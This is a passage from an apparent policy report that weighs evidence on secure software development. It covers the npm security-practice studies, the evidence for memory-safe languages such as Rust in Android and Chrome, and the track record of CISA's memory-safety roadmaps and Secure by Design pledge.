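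*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) is a much larger study that does not rely on what makers say. It covers 146,951 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code that programmers reuse in their own software. An automated tool, OpenSSF Scorecard, gave each project up to 10 points for visible practices such as code review. The researchers compared the scores with the number of known, unfixed vulnerabilities in each project and in the other packages it depends on. They also measured how long each package kept using outdated dependencies.

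Projects with higher scores had fewer vulnerabilities and updated their dependencies sooner. Both findings held when Zahan and Williams matched projects above and below the median score by age, size, popularity, and number of contributions and dependencies. But among the 15% of packages with the necessary data, the higher-scoring projects took about 75 days longer to replace dependencies with known vulnerabilities, against an average of 1,085 days. The delay appeared mainly in smaller, older projects, where the researchers suspect that security practices add to the workload.

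The link between the overall score and fewer vulnerabilities is weaker than it looks. It is partly built in, because one of the checks in the score is whether the project has unfixed vulnerabilities. The results for individual practices avoid this problem, but they don't show that the practices prevent flaws. Declaring a software licence was associated with fewer vulnerabilities, even though a licence cannot prevent a flaw. It is more likely that conscientious maintainers both declare licences and keep vulnerabilities down. Code review might prevent flaws, but it was associated with more of them, perhaps because reviewers find flaws that would otherwise stay unknown.

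Zahan and Williams acknowledge that data from a single point in time cannot show whether the practices came before the results, and that developers' skill or resources might explain both. In an earlier study of 2,422 packages, by contrast, those that followed more practices had more vulnerabilities. The new study is larger and more careful, but a regulator should not read it as an estimate of what would happen if the law forced a careless project to adopt the same practices.

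### The claim that early fixes are 100 times cheaper

Advocates of secure design often say the process pays for itself, because fixing a flaw at the design stage costs a hundredth of what it costs later. They usually attribute this figure to the "IBM Systems Science Institute". In the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Secure By Design* (2024), outside advisers to the agency reported finding no evidence that this institute was an official research body. The institute appears to have been an internal IBM programme that has not existed since the 1980s. The software engineer Barry Boehm made a similar claim in 1988, but the advisers could not establish which costs he had counted, and programmers now work very differently.

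The committee noted that people generally accept that fixing flaws early saves money, and recommended studies to find out whether it does. There is good reason to expect some saving, since a maker that catches a flaw during design does not have to write a patch and get it to every customer.

Even if fixing a flaw after release really costs 100 times as much as preventing it, prevention may not save the maker money. Suppose preventing a flaw costs $1,000 and fixing it after release costs $100,000. If only one such flaw in 200 is ever discovered, prevention saves the maker an average of $500 per flaw, which is less than it costs. If one in 20 is discovered, it saves an average of $5,000. AI tools that uncover old flaws therefore strengthen the business case for prevention, whatever the true ratio is. This calculation also leaves out customers' losses, which the maker mostly doesn't pay.

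The advisers also doubted that insecurity drives customers away. SolarWinds, whose software updates carried hackers' code to nearly 18,000 organisations in 2020, still had more than 300,000 customers four years later. The advisers suggested that if further research found no measurable financial effect, it might make sense to stop using economic arguments to persuade software makers.

### Which practices have evidence behind them

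The best evidence on actual losses concerns the organisations that run software. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies that linked security measures to real incidents. Reducing the attack surface was consistently the most effective measure, and fast patching came second. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that "hardened" their systems, for example by removing unnecessary services, were 5.58 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The figure for the next best measure was 2.92.

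This supports the part of the SDL that deals with default settings. If customers with less exposed software suffer fewer incidents, a maker that ships its product with unneeded features turned off should be able to prevent incidents for many of them. That is an inference, because the studies compared customers, not products. Most were also correlational, and careful organisations may differ in other ways. Woods and Seymour both worked for Coalition, an insurer that supplied some of the data, though their main findings support routine maintenance over anything an insurer sells.

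Microsoft found that requiring a second proof of identity at login reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99%, but in Marsh's study of whole organisations the same measure was the least effective of eleven. Woods and Seymour concluded in their review that how an organisation implements a measure matters more than whether it has it, and that mandating specific measures is unlikely to reduce risk. A rule that only requires software makers to do threat modelling would have the same weakness, because a careless threat model would satisfy it.

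Of the steps software makers take themselves, fuzzing has the most direct evidence. Poll reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz project has used it since 2016 to find more than 36,000 bugs in over 1,000 open-source projects. Not all of these bugs are vulnerabilities, and the count doesn't show how many remain, but each is a real defect that developers can fix. Static analysis tools also find real flaws, but it is unclear which tools work best, partly because vendors are reluctant to take part in comparisons.

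The evidence for threat modelling is mostly expert judgement. Microsoft's security team ranked it first among the parts of the SDL, but Lipner and Howard say the ranking came from the team's observations and opinions. They add that bug counts understate its value because it stops engineers from creating flaws. That may well be true, but it makes the practice very hard to test.

The evidence for training programmers is no stronger. Microsoft required annual training, but always alongside the other steps, so its figures cannot isolate the effect of training. Marsh found that organisations with cybersecurity training made fewer insurance claims, but that result isn't specific to teaching programmers to write safer code. An IBM study in the same review found that building security into software development was associated with the largest reduction in the cost of a data breach. All the organisations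 in that comparison had suffered a breach, so the study cannot show whether the practice prevents breaches.

Poll concluded that makers do best when they build protection into the tools and platforms that programmers use. One common attack tricks a user's browser into sending requests the user never intended. It became less of a problem after web platforms added protection, without every programmer having to learn about it. Google had similar success against another common web flaw by changing the interface through which programmers put text on a page, so that the unsafe method no longer worked. Prepared statements similarly protect against SQL injection, but many programmers still don't use them. A memory-safe language goes further because it prevents memory errors by default.

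## Do memory-safe languages reduce vulnerabilities, and did government pressure spread them?

Memory errors are the largest group of serious flaws in programs written in C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers. Microsoft's share of about 70% is typical. According to *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security*, which collects such figures, 173 of the 261 vulnerabilities Apple fixed in iOS 12 (66%) were memory errors. Google's Chrome developers attribute around 70% of the browser's serious flaws to memory errors.

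A software maker that adopts a memory-safe language should have fewer vulnerabilities even if its programmers are no more careful than before. Since 2023, security agencies in five countries have urged makers to switch. Adoption of these languages therefore tests both whether better design reduces vulnerabilities and whether government pressure changes what makers do.

### How memory errors happen

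A program keeps its data in a row of numbered memory cells. Suppose a program written in C sets aside 16 cells for a visitor's name and uses the seventeenth to record whether the visitor is an administrator. C does not check that the name fits, so if an attacker sends a name of 17 characters, the last one overwrites the administrator setting. This error is called a buffer overflow. The Rust Foundation's *Does Using Rust Really Make Our Software Safer?* describes a real case in Nucleus, a networking library for devices. An attacker could crash a device by overwriting a few bits, and a more skilled one might have replaced the program's own instructions, which are also stored in memory.

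Programs in C or C++ have to release memory they no longer need, and a use-after-free occurs when a program uses memory it has already released. Suppose a browser releases the memory for a closed window, but another part of the browser still holds the address of that memory. The browser then reuses the memory for text from an attacker's web page. When the other part follows the old address, it treats the attacker's text as the window's data, which may include the location of the next instruction to run.

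Rust, a language designed for the same low-level work as C and C++, handles the two errors differently. It tracks the length of every array, and its compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) adds a check wherever it cannot tell in advance that an access will stay inside the array. A name that is too long stops the program, so an attacker may still be able to crash it but can't change the neighbouring memory.

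Rust's compiler prevents use-after-free errors before the program runs. Every value has one owner, and Rust frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through a reference, but the compiler's borrow checker rejects the program if a reference could outlive the value. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) sets out a further rule that a value can have, at any one time, either one reference that may change it or many that may only read it. Without this rule, one part of a program could delete or move data while another was reading it.

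Java also prevents both errors, but it relies on a separate process that tracks which memory is still in use, which reduces speed and control. Operating systems need low-level control (Vander Stoep 2025, *Rust in Android*), so Google introduced Rust into Android as a direct alternative to C and C++.

Some tasks, such as communicating with hardware, require operations that the compiler can't verify. Programmers put these operations in blocks marked "unsafe", where they take responsibility for a few properties. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* points out that the borrow checker still applies inside these blocks. Memory errors in Rust nearly always involve an unsafe block, so reviewers can focus on those blocks when looking for them.

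### Why a maker can leave its old code alone

A maker with tens of millions of lines of C++ can't rewrite them all, and at first sight a safer language for new code would leave most of the danger in place. In 2024 Google argued that this is wrong because vulnerabilities have a half-life. People gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so most of those that remain are in code that programmers wrote or changed recently. If *t* is the age of the code in years and *L* is the average lifetime of a vulnerability, then

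density at age *t* = density when new × exp(−*t*/*L*)

In Android and Chrome, *L* is about 2.5 years. For five-year-old code, exp(−5/2.5) is 0.135, so new code has about 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues found in a 2022 study of open-source software, the ratio is 3.4, which corresponds to an *L* of about 4.1 years.

Suppose a maker's new C++ code has added 100 memory flaws a year for many years. With an *L* of 2.5 years, its product contains about 250 hidden flaws, and people find 100 a year. The maker then writes all new code in Rust. After five years, only about 34 of the hidden flaws remain and people find about 14 a year, even though nobody has rewritten any old code. By contrast, a maker that kept writing new code in C++ while translating the same number of lines of five-year-old code would remove about one flaw for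 every 7.4 it added.

No large software maker can switch that abruptly. Google simulated a ten-year move to memory-safe languages in a product whose total code doubled every six years. Memory flaws fell sharply by the final year of the simulation, even though the product contained more C and C++ than at the start.

The model uses lifetimes measured from flaws that people have found, so it may underestimate how many very old ones remain. Curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on more than 30 billion devices, is an example. Its maintainers fixed a flaw almost 25 years old in December 2024 (OSnews) and another 25-year-old flaw in June 2026 (Paganini, 2026, *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*). Even with an average lifetime of 4.1 years, only about one flaw in 450 should last that long. Curl had only 3,300 lines of code in 1998, so it probably had too few early flaws for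 two of them to be likely to last 25 years.

AI tools are now finding more of these old flaws. If makers fix them before attackers exploit them, old code will become safe faster than the model predicts. If attackers find them first, leaving old code alone will prove riskier than Google's calculation suggests.

### Android's results

The Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024, and less than 20% in 2025.

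A share can fall because the other flaws increase, so the absolute numbers matter more. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Google had counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year. Dividing these counts by the shares gives an estimate of the rest:

| | 2019 | 2024 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
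| Memory-safety vulnerabilities | 223 | 36 |
| Share of all vulnerabilities | 76% | 24% |
| All vulnerabilities (estimate) | 293 | 150 |
| Other vulnerabilities (estimate) | 70 | 114 |

Memory errors fell by 84%, and the total number of flaws fell by about half. Other flaws seem to have risen by about 60%, perhaps because Android grew or because researchers who found fewer memory errors looked for other kinds of flaws. If other flaws had stayed at 70, memory errors would have made up 34% of the total in 2024, so the published percentages make the improvement look somewhat larger than it was. But Google says that memory errors tend to be more severe than other flaws and that attackers are more likely to exploit them. If so, the danger fell by more than the total number of flaws did.

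Memory flaws rose slightly in 2023, interrupting the decline, which Google attributed to an unusually high number of reports that year. The figures also end before the surge in AI-assisted discovery. Google's Android update fixed 25 vulnerabilities in October 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*), but Arghire counted more than 200 in the November update. If most of the extra flaws are old memory errors in C and C++, memory flaws' share for 2026 could rise again even if the quality of new code has not changed.

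Rust's contribution to the fall is harder to measure. Google first reported the decline in 2022, but Vander Stoep's chart of the code that Google's own engineers added shows very little Rust before 2023. Those engineers added about as much Rust as C++ in 2024 and slightly more in 2025. Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, must therefore account for some of the early improvement, and Google's efforts to make its existing C and C++ safer may account for some too. Google noted that the fall was steeper than in its simulation and suggested those efforts as a possible reason. The Android totals are evidence for the combined effect of Google's programme, in which memory-safe languages were central.

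### How much safer is the Rust code itself?

Comparing flaws per line of code in each language avoids some of these problems. By November 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. It was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image-handling component, and Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator puts inaccessible zones around large blocks of memory, which would have turned an attack into a crash anyway.

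One flaw in 5 million lines is a density of 0.2 per million lines. Vander Stoep put the historical density for Android's C and C++ code at close to 1,000 per million lines and described the improvement as more than a thousandfold.

A single flaw is a tiny sample, however. If flaws turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The upper end of a 95% interval is the average at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing one flaw or none, which is about 5.6:

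- Best estimate: 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 per million lines, or 5,000 times lower than C and C++
- Upper limit: 5.6 ÷ 5 = 1.1 per million lines, or about 900 times lower

People have also had decades to find the flaws in Android's C and C++, but most of its Rust is only a few years old, so some of the Rust's flaws are presumably still hidden. The decay model gives a rough correction. If the average line of Rust were only one year old, people would have found about a third of its flaws, since 1 − exp(−1/2.5) is 0.33. With that correction, Rust's density would still be about 300 times lower than that of C and C++, even at the upper limit.

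This correction holds only if people search for flaws in Rust code as hard as they do in C++. They may not, since attackers and researchers tend to look where they have found flaws before. Vander Stoep also did not explain how Google arrived at the figure of 1,000, and no outsider has repeated the comparison. Google's engineers may have chosen Rust for components that were easier to get right. These are good reasons not to quote "1,000 times safer" as a property of the language, but such errors would have to be enormous to eliminate the difference.

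Google had found one memory flaw in the unsafe blocks of Android's Rust code, which sceptics of the language often point to. These blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, and would be expected to contain around 200 memory flaws if they were as dangerous as C++. Vander Stoep suggested that they do better because most of Rust's checks still apply inside them, programmers keep them small and separate, and reviewers study them more closely.

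Rust also seems to have saved Google's engineers time. For medium and large changes, they withdrew Rust code after release about a quarter as often as C++ code, and they spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size from overlapping groups of programmers, so it is less likely that Rust did better because it attracted the best programmers. If other software makers had the same experience, they would have a commercial reason to switch even without government pressure.

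### Does the result hold outside Android?

Chrome is a useful contrast because Google also makes it but has left most of it in C++. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the Chrome security team fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. One bug, which could have let an attacker read files on a user's computer, had survived for more than 13 years. In August, Google (2026) listed 327 security fixes for version 152, and the critical ones included use-after-free errors in two components.

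The Chrome team had spent years on fuzzing and on protections that make C++ mistakes harder to exploit, and 97% of Chrome's own code now passes strict compiler checks for unsafe handling of arrays. The flaws that AI tools found in 2026 had still survived these measures. Google plans to extend the protections, including one meant to neutralise up to 90% of use-after-free errors in the main part of Chrome's graphics process. But the team expects diminishing returns within a few years, because runtime checks slow programs down.

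Google is therefore replacing the parts of Chrome with the worst record, such as those that interpret images and fonts, with Rust code. Android has focused on new code instead, but the same reasoning supports rewriting a component that has many flaws for its age. The Rust replacements can still have flaws. Averlon's *CVE-2026-87528* records a flaw in Chrome labelled "Type confusion in Rust". Type confusion means that a program mistakes one kind of data for another, and this flaw could have let a malicious web page run code outside Chrome's protective sandbox.

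The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, received its first CVE for Rust code in December 2025. The maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh, 2025) wrote that the flaw could only cause a crash, and that the project had issued 159 CVEs for C code on the same day. The kernel contains far more C than Rust, so these counts are weak evidence that Rust is safer. The flaw itself is more informative because it involved an unsafe block, where the kernel's programmers had set a safety condition that the compiler could not check.

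CVE counts also overstate Rust's vulnerabilities relative to C's. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warned against comparing the two because their communities report potential memory errors differently. If an unusual use of a supposedly safe function in a Rust library could corrupt memory, maintainers may record a vulnerability in the library even if no real program uses the function that way. C functions carry no such guarantee, so people would normally blame the program that misused the function. *What constitutes a vulnerability?*, written by a Rust developer, criticises requesting CVEs for possible misuse. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) mentions more than 900 known vulnerabilities in public Rust code, but because of this difference in reporting, that number can't be compared with a similar count for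 C.

In 2026 several researchers searched Rust code for flaws with AI tools, which helps answer the worry that Rust code looked safe only because few people had examined it. *rust-in-peace* (2026), Sergey Gordeychik's August message to a security mailing list, reported 63 flaws in Rust projects, each confirmed by a working demonstration. They included crashes, inputs that made programs extremely slow, ordinary logic errors, and some numerical errors that reached unsafe code. Gordeychik concluded that Rust removes many memory-safety bugs but not security bugs in general. The message does not give the amount of code searched or the number of memory errors, so it can't confirm or refute Google's density figure. But crashes and slowdowns are what one would expect in code where most memory errors are impossible.

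Microsoft's FORGE Lab also used an AI system to find memory errors in Rust's standard library (Bae, *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, 2026). A program with no unsafe blocks of its own could trigger some of them. The library's unsafe code had relied on assumptions that could fail, such as that user-supplied code would behave correctly. These bugs matter because programmers rely on the standard library to be safe.

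The Rust compiler has faults too. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that Anthropic's Claude found one that had gone unnoticed for more than seven years. It let a five-line program with no unsafe code read memory it had already freed. Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, describes another, reported in October. The Rust project judged that exploiting this older fault would take deliberately malicious source code. An attacker who can insert source code into a product usually has easier ways to do damage, so such faults undermine Rust's theoretical guarantee more than they endanger ordinary users.

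The most prominent dissenter is Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl so far in 2026 and judged that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them, or 17%. In 2024 the share was about 40% of all curl's flaws and about half of the severe ones, so the answer depends on the period and on which flaws one counts. Many of the flaws that AI tools report in curl are minor. Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities to the project in November, of which the maintainers accepted five and rated all five low severity.

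Stenberg also objects to rewriting working software. Someone recently used AI agents to translate curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, reportedly for $8,600. This took about three weeks, during which curl's developers fixed more than 200 bugs that remained in the translation. Stenberg argues that curl's value comes from decades of corrections and the people who keep making them.

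This disagreement with Google is smaller than it looks, because Google also advises makers to leave most old code alone, and the decay model predicts less benefit for a mature program that grows slowly than for one like Android. Curl's 14 avoidable flaws in 185,000 lines also amount to about 76 per million lines in less than a year, even though it is one of the most closely examined C programs in the world. Curl's result shows that the gain from a memory-safe language depends on how many of a product's flaws are memory errors. Rust alone would not have helped MOVEit, whose flaw was in a database command, because a Rust programmer can also build such a command from a visitor's text.

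### Did the agencies cause the change?

The timing suggests that government pressure did not start the move to memory-safe languages. The Android team began the shift around 2019, which Google attributes to the increasing cost and complexity of managing memory flaws. In July of that year, Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) also called for a change, arguing that "Tools and guidance are demonstrably not preventing this class of vulnerabilities".

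The US campaign began about four years later. In 2023 CISA urged software makers to publish a "memory safety roadmap" as proof that they intended to eliminate these flaws. That December it published a guide to such roadmaps with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. According to Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities*, a roadmap was supposed to include phases with dates and outcomes, a date for using memory-safe languages in new systems, and plans for training developers and handling code from outside suppliers.

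In October 2024 CISA and the FBI added a deadline, asking software makers to publish a roadmap by 1 January 2026 for existing products in memory-unsafe languages. The request was part of their guidance on bad practices, which was aimed mainly at makers that supply critical infrastructure. It was non-binding, so a maker that ignored it faced no penalty. Crouse (2024), in *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, explains that makers were also supposed to demonstrate that the roadmap would reduce memory flaws and that they were making a "reasonable effort" to follow it. The deadline applied only to the roadmap, and makers could take much longer to replace the code.

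The agencies revised the document in January 2025 after public comments, adding context about memory-safe languages. Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, called the document controversial because some in the industry saw it as a possible step towards liability. In June 2025 CISA and the NSA published a separate guide on the difficulties of adopting memory-safe languages. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* still called the languages the most comprehensive protection against memory errors, and encouraged organisations to support their adoption.

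By May 2026, CISA had not reported how many makers published a roadmap by the deadline, and no other reliable count appears to exist. Some companies that signed CISA's voluntary pledge reportedly mentioned roadmaps in their progress reports, but those mentions don't show how many makers complied. This was a failure of the policy's design, because the agencies chose a result that would have been easy to check and then apparently did not check it. Even a complete count would have measured only promises. To learn whether products changed, the agencies would have needed each maker's share of new code in memory-safe languages, from several years before the guidance to several years after.

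Google is also a poor test of whether the guidance worked, because it was already doing what the agencies wanted. Such guidance is meant for makers that lag behind, and nobody has published comparable figures for them. A more plausible effect is that the agencies gave engineers an argument to use with managers and customers. In 2025, Google cited the NSA's and CISA's recognition of Rust when it explained why it had used the language to let Android phones exchange files with Apple's AirDrop. The endorsement was useful to Google even though it had adopted Rust years earlier.

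The campaign also influenced debate among supporters of C++. Responding to the agencies' advice in *C++ Safety, In Context* (ACCU, 2024), the C++ expert Herb Sutter agreed that C++ makes it too easy to write vulnerable code by default, but argued that stricter enforcement of known rules on four kinds of error would address the agencies' immediate concerns. If that approach succeeds, the guidance may have improved software in a language it discouraged. Chrome's recent record suggests that hardening existing C++ helps but leaves many flaws.

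Governments can also make it cheaper to switch to memory-safe languages. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called TRACTOR to automate the translation of old C code into Rust. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) provides tests for comparing the translation tools. The inexpensive translation of curl suggests that AI is already lowering the cost of the first draft. A maker would still have to test the new code, keep it up to date and train its programmers to maintain it, and for many products those costs will matter more than the cost of translation.

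## Did the US pledge and federal purchasing rules change what software makers do?

CISA asked software makers for many things, including a memory-safety roadmap, but it usually couldn't require them. In May 2024 it tried to get firmer commitments through a pledge, in which companies signed on to a list of goals and promised to report within a year. Around the same time, the federal government began requiring its suppliers to sign a form about how they build software.

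### What the signatories promised

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* covers software and cloud services for organisations, not consumer products or physical devices. A company that signs it promises a "good-faith effort" towards seven goals over the following year:

- Get more customers to use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.
- Reduce default passwords, which are the same on every copy of a product.
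- Reduce at least one whole type of vulnerability.
- Get more customers to install patches.
- Publish a policy that tells outside researchers how to report flaws and promises not to sue those who follow it in good faith.
- Issue prompt CVEs for serious flaws, with accurate details of the type of flaw and the product.
- Give customers the records they need to detect an intrusion, such as login logs.

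These goals are sensible, but their terms are loose. One of CISA's examples for the third is to use prepared statements consistently, which would have prevented the MOVEit attack. A company decides which products to start with and how to measure its progress, and a blog post can serve as evidence for most of the goals. If it makes no progress, CISA merely encourages it to explain why. The disclosure policy is the only goal that a company has clearly either met or not.

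A company that already meets one of the pledge's goals can sign and describe what it already does. CISA had good reason to allow this, since it wanted the best software makers to set an example. But a company can then keep its promise without changing anything, so even if every company kept its promises, that would not show that the pledge had worked. CISA also states that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence".

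### How many signed, and how many reported

The pledge began with 68 companies on 8 May 2024 and had 248 six months later. Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reported about 300 in April 2025. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) gives the latest count, 367, taken from CISA's website in July 2026.

Far fewer companies have published results. Jack Cable, a CISA adviser who helped lead the programme, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that "maybe 15 or so" reports had shown concrete, measurable progress by the autumn of 2024. CISA's web page *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed reports from ten companies in June 2025, a month after the first 68 signatories reached their one-year deadline. The page therefore included at most 15% of that group.

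The true share is higher, because CISA's list was incomplete. It left out Trend Micro, a security company that had published a goal-by-goal report, and Google, whose work Cable had praised. These gaps matter because publicity was the only penalty for doing nothing. Cable had said that CISA would not remove companies from the pledge, since customers could see who had failed to report. But a customer who didn't find a company on the page couldn't tell whether the company had done nothing or CISA had missed its report.

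Cable had two further plans for holding companies to account. A civil-society organisation would independently assess their progress, and CISA would publish its own reports using data on CVEs and disclosure policies. Neither plan appears to have happened.

### Which changes did the pledge cause?

Some signatories changed their products. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* gives examples from five of them six months into the pledge, and CISA's progress page adds one from Snowflake, which stores data for other businesses.

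| Company | Change | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Compulsory MFA for administrator accounts from July 2024 | AWS says it was "well aligned" with the pledge when it signed |
| Microsoft | Compulsory MFA for users of three cloud services from mid-October 2024 | A security overhaul that began in November 2023 |
| Microsoft | CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services from late June 2024 | The same overhaul; the pledge did not require this |
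| Fortinet | Automatic updates on entry-level devices | No other cause reported |
| Okta | A target of MFA for all administrators, from 91% | Okta links the target to the pledge |
| Snowflake | A plan to block password-only logins by November 2025 | Thefts from its customers' accounts in 2024 |

AWS reported the most impressive figure, with nearly 700,000 customers enrolling in MFA for the first time between April and autumn 2024. These customers changed how they protect themselves, which goes further than a new company policy. But the count starts before CISA launched the pledge, and AWS did not say how many customers would normally enrol in such a period.

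Microsoft would probably have made MFA compulsory without the pledge, though the pledge may have affected the date. Its Secure Future Initiative, a response to years of hacks, was already six months old when the pledge began. Several other achievements Microsoft reported also began before the pledge. It set out its plan to give customers more log data in October 2023, promised that year to halve the time it took to fix cloud flaws, and had been including the type of flaw in its CVEs since January 2024.

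Snowflake had a similar reason to value MFA, regardless of the government pledge. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to copy data from the accounts of many of its customers, including Ticketmaster and AT&T. A password alone was enough to log in to those accounts.

The best evidence that the pledge itself had an effect comes from Okta, which makes login systems. Its security chief, David Bradbury, said that while making the commitment the company found "exceptions and edge cases" in its default settings and planned to close them. A pledge could plausibly work this way, because a company about to make a public promise has a reason to check whether its claims are true. The improvement was modest, though, as Okta already had 91% of administrators using multi-factor authentication.

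Fortinet, which makes firewalls, is a weaker example of the same kind. It had eliminated default passwords and published a disclosure policy before it signed the pledge, but it added automatic updates to its cheaper devices afterwards. The company said these updates had "measurably increased" the number of customers installing patches, but it gave no figure.

Letting companies judge themselves also made the reports unreliable. In late 2024 the security company Sophos said it had met the "core requirements" of all seven goals. In July 2025, according to Bright Defense, Sophos said it had made progress but had not fully achieved every goal. Both statements could be honest if Sophos had raised its own standard in between, but customers would have no common standard for comparing Sophos with other signatories.

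Cable argued that the pledge had "exceeded expectations", citing the detail in the companies' reports and monthly meetings where about 150 people heard engineers from different companies explain what they had done. He claimed that it had "significant impacts across the internet ecosystem" and also that it helped companies make small improvements faster than before. The evidence fits the second, more modest claim better. Companies already had reasons to make most of the known changes, and a public deadline may have moved some of them forward by months.

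Some critics of the pledge supported the idea behind it. Bugcrowd, a signatory that sells vulnerability-reporting services, complained after six months that many companies had shown no tangible public progress and that the pledge could become a "checkbox exercise". It wanted CISA to publish an annual report and suggested that lasting change might require regulation or purchasing standards. Jon Clay of Trend Micro told The Record that the signatories were a very small fraction of the world's developers. Many were also security companies, which have more reason than most to care about software security. Progress Software, the maker of MOVEit, was not among the 267 names in an earlier version of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*.

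### Comparing signatories with everyone else

Nobody appears to have compared signatories with similar companies that did not sign. That comparison matters because companies may improve for reasons other than the pledge. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) examined the 40 large companies in Germany's DAX stock index and found that the number giving outside researchers a way to report vulnerabilities rose from 20 in 2023 to 37 by January 2025. Hardly any of these companies had signed the US pledge, so it can explain little of the increase. New European security rules are a likelier cause.

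If the share of signatories with such a channel had risen by 45 percentage points over the same period, the 42.5-point rise in Germany would leave only 2.5 points to attribute to the pledge. The German companies are an imperfect comparison group because most aren't software makers, but their record suggests that disclosure policies were spreading quickly whether or not companies signed the pledge.

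Attackers have continued to exploit flaws in signatories' software. *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV)* lists a flaw in Cisco's firewall software that CISA added in September 2025, giving federal agencies until 26 September to begin dealing with it. The flaw was a buffer overflow, a type of flaw the pledge aims to reduce, and it let an attacker run code on the firewall. In 2026 attackers also exploited software from BeyondTrust, another signatory.

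Two cases cannot show that the pledge failed. Attackers like to target widely used security products, the faulty code may be older than the pledge, and each company was free to work on a different type of flaw. A fairer test would count the exploited flaws in each signatory's products before and after it signed, then do the same for competitors that did not sign. CISA keeps the list of signatories and a list of exploited flaws, so it could have attempted this with little effort.

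CISA published an industry-wide review in August 2026, covering fiscal years 2024 and 2025. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types of flaw that have ranked among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Three of the ten most common types would have counted as "unforgivable" in 2007. CISA blamed organisational culture and poor adoption of secure design, and Zorz concluded that too many software makers had moved too slowly.

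The review is much gloomier than Cable's assessment, but the two don't strictly conflict. Cable was describing the companies that had reported progress, while the review covers the whole industry, including the years before the pledge. Still, by CISA's own account, the problem the pledge addressed was common two years later.

### The Veracode figures

Veracode's data offer some support for the wider Secure by Design campaign that CISA launched in April 2023. At the time of the launch, 70% of applications had at least one of the ten most critical types of web flaw, according to Veracode, so about 30% had none. The share with none was 32% in 2020 and 52% in 2025. If these figures are comparable, all of the improvement came after the campaign began.

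Cyentia Institute's *2025 State of Software Security* (2025), which analyses data from Veracode, a signatory of the pledge, credits the campaign with the better results. That is possible, but 22 percentage points in two years would be a lot for a voluntary programme to achieve, especially as the pledge started only in May 2024. The applications Veracode scans also change from year to year, so a different mix of customers could explain part of the rise. The figures combine signatories with Veracode's other customers, so they cannot show whether signatories improved more.

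Other measures from the same company got worse. Veracode calls flaws left unfixed for more than a year "security debt", and the most serious of these "critical" debt. The figures below combine Veracode (2024), Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) and Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with security debt | 42% | 42% | 49% |
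| Organisations with security debt | 71% | 74% | 82% |
| Organisations with critical debt | 46% | 50% | 60% |
| Share of findings both severe and highly exploitable | – | 8.3% | 11.3% |

Timing alone does not show that CISA caused either the improvement up to 2025 or the deterioration in 2026. Security debt depends on how fast organisations fix flaws as well as how many they create, and Cyentia found that the median organisation fixes only about 10% of its flaws each month. If programmers produce code faster but fix flaws at the same rate, debt will grow even if each line of new code is safer.

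The improvement and the deterioration are also partly in different code. The better results on web flaws are for code that organisations wrote themselves, while 66% of critical debt in 2026 was in third-party code, such as open-source components. A company could therefore do what the pledge asks with its own code and still ship a product with serious old flaws.

### What became of the programme

All three leaders of the programme announced their departures before the first signatories' one-year deadline. Cable left in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their resignations on 21 April, 17 days before that deadline. TechCentral.ie's *CISA’s Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025) reports that they accepted the Trump administration's deferred resignation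 offer, and that companies had been urging CISA to scale back its campaign.

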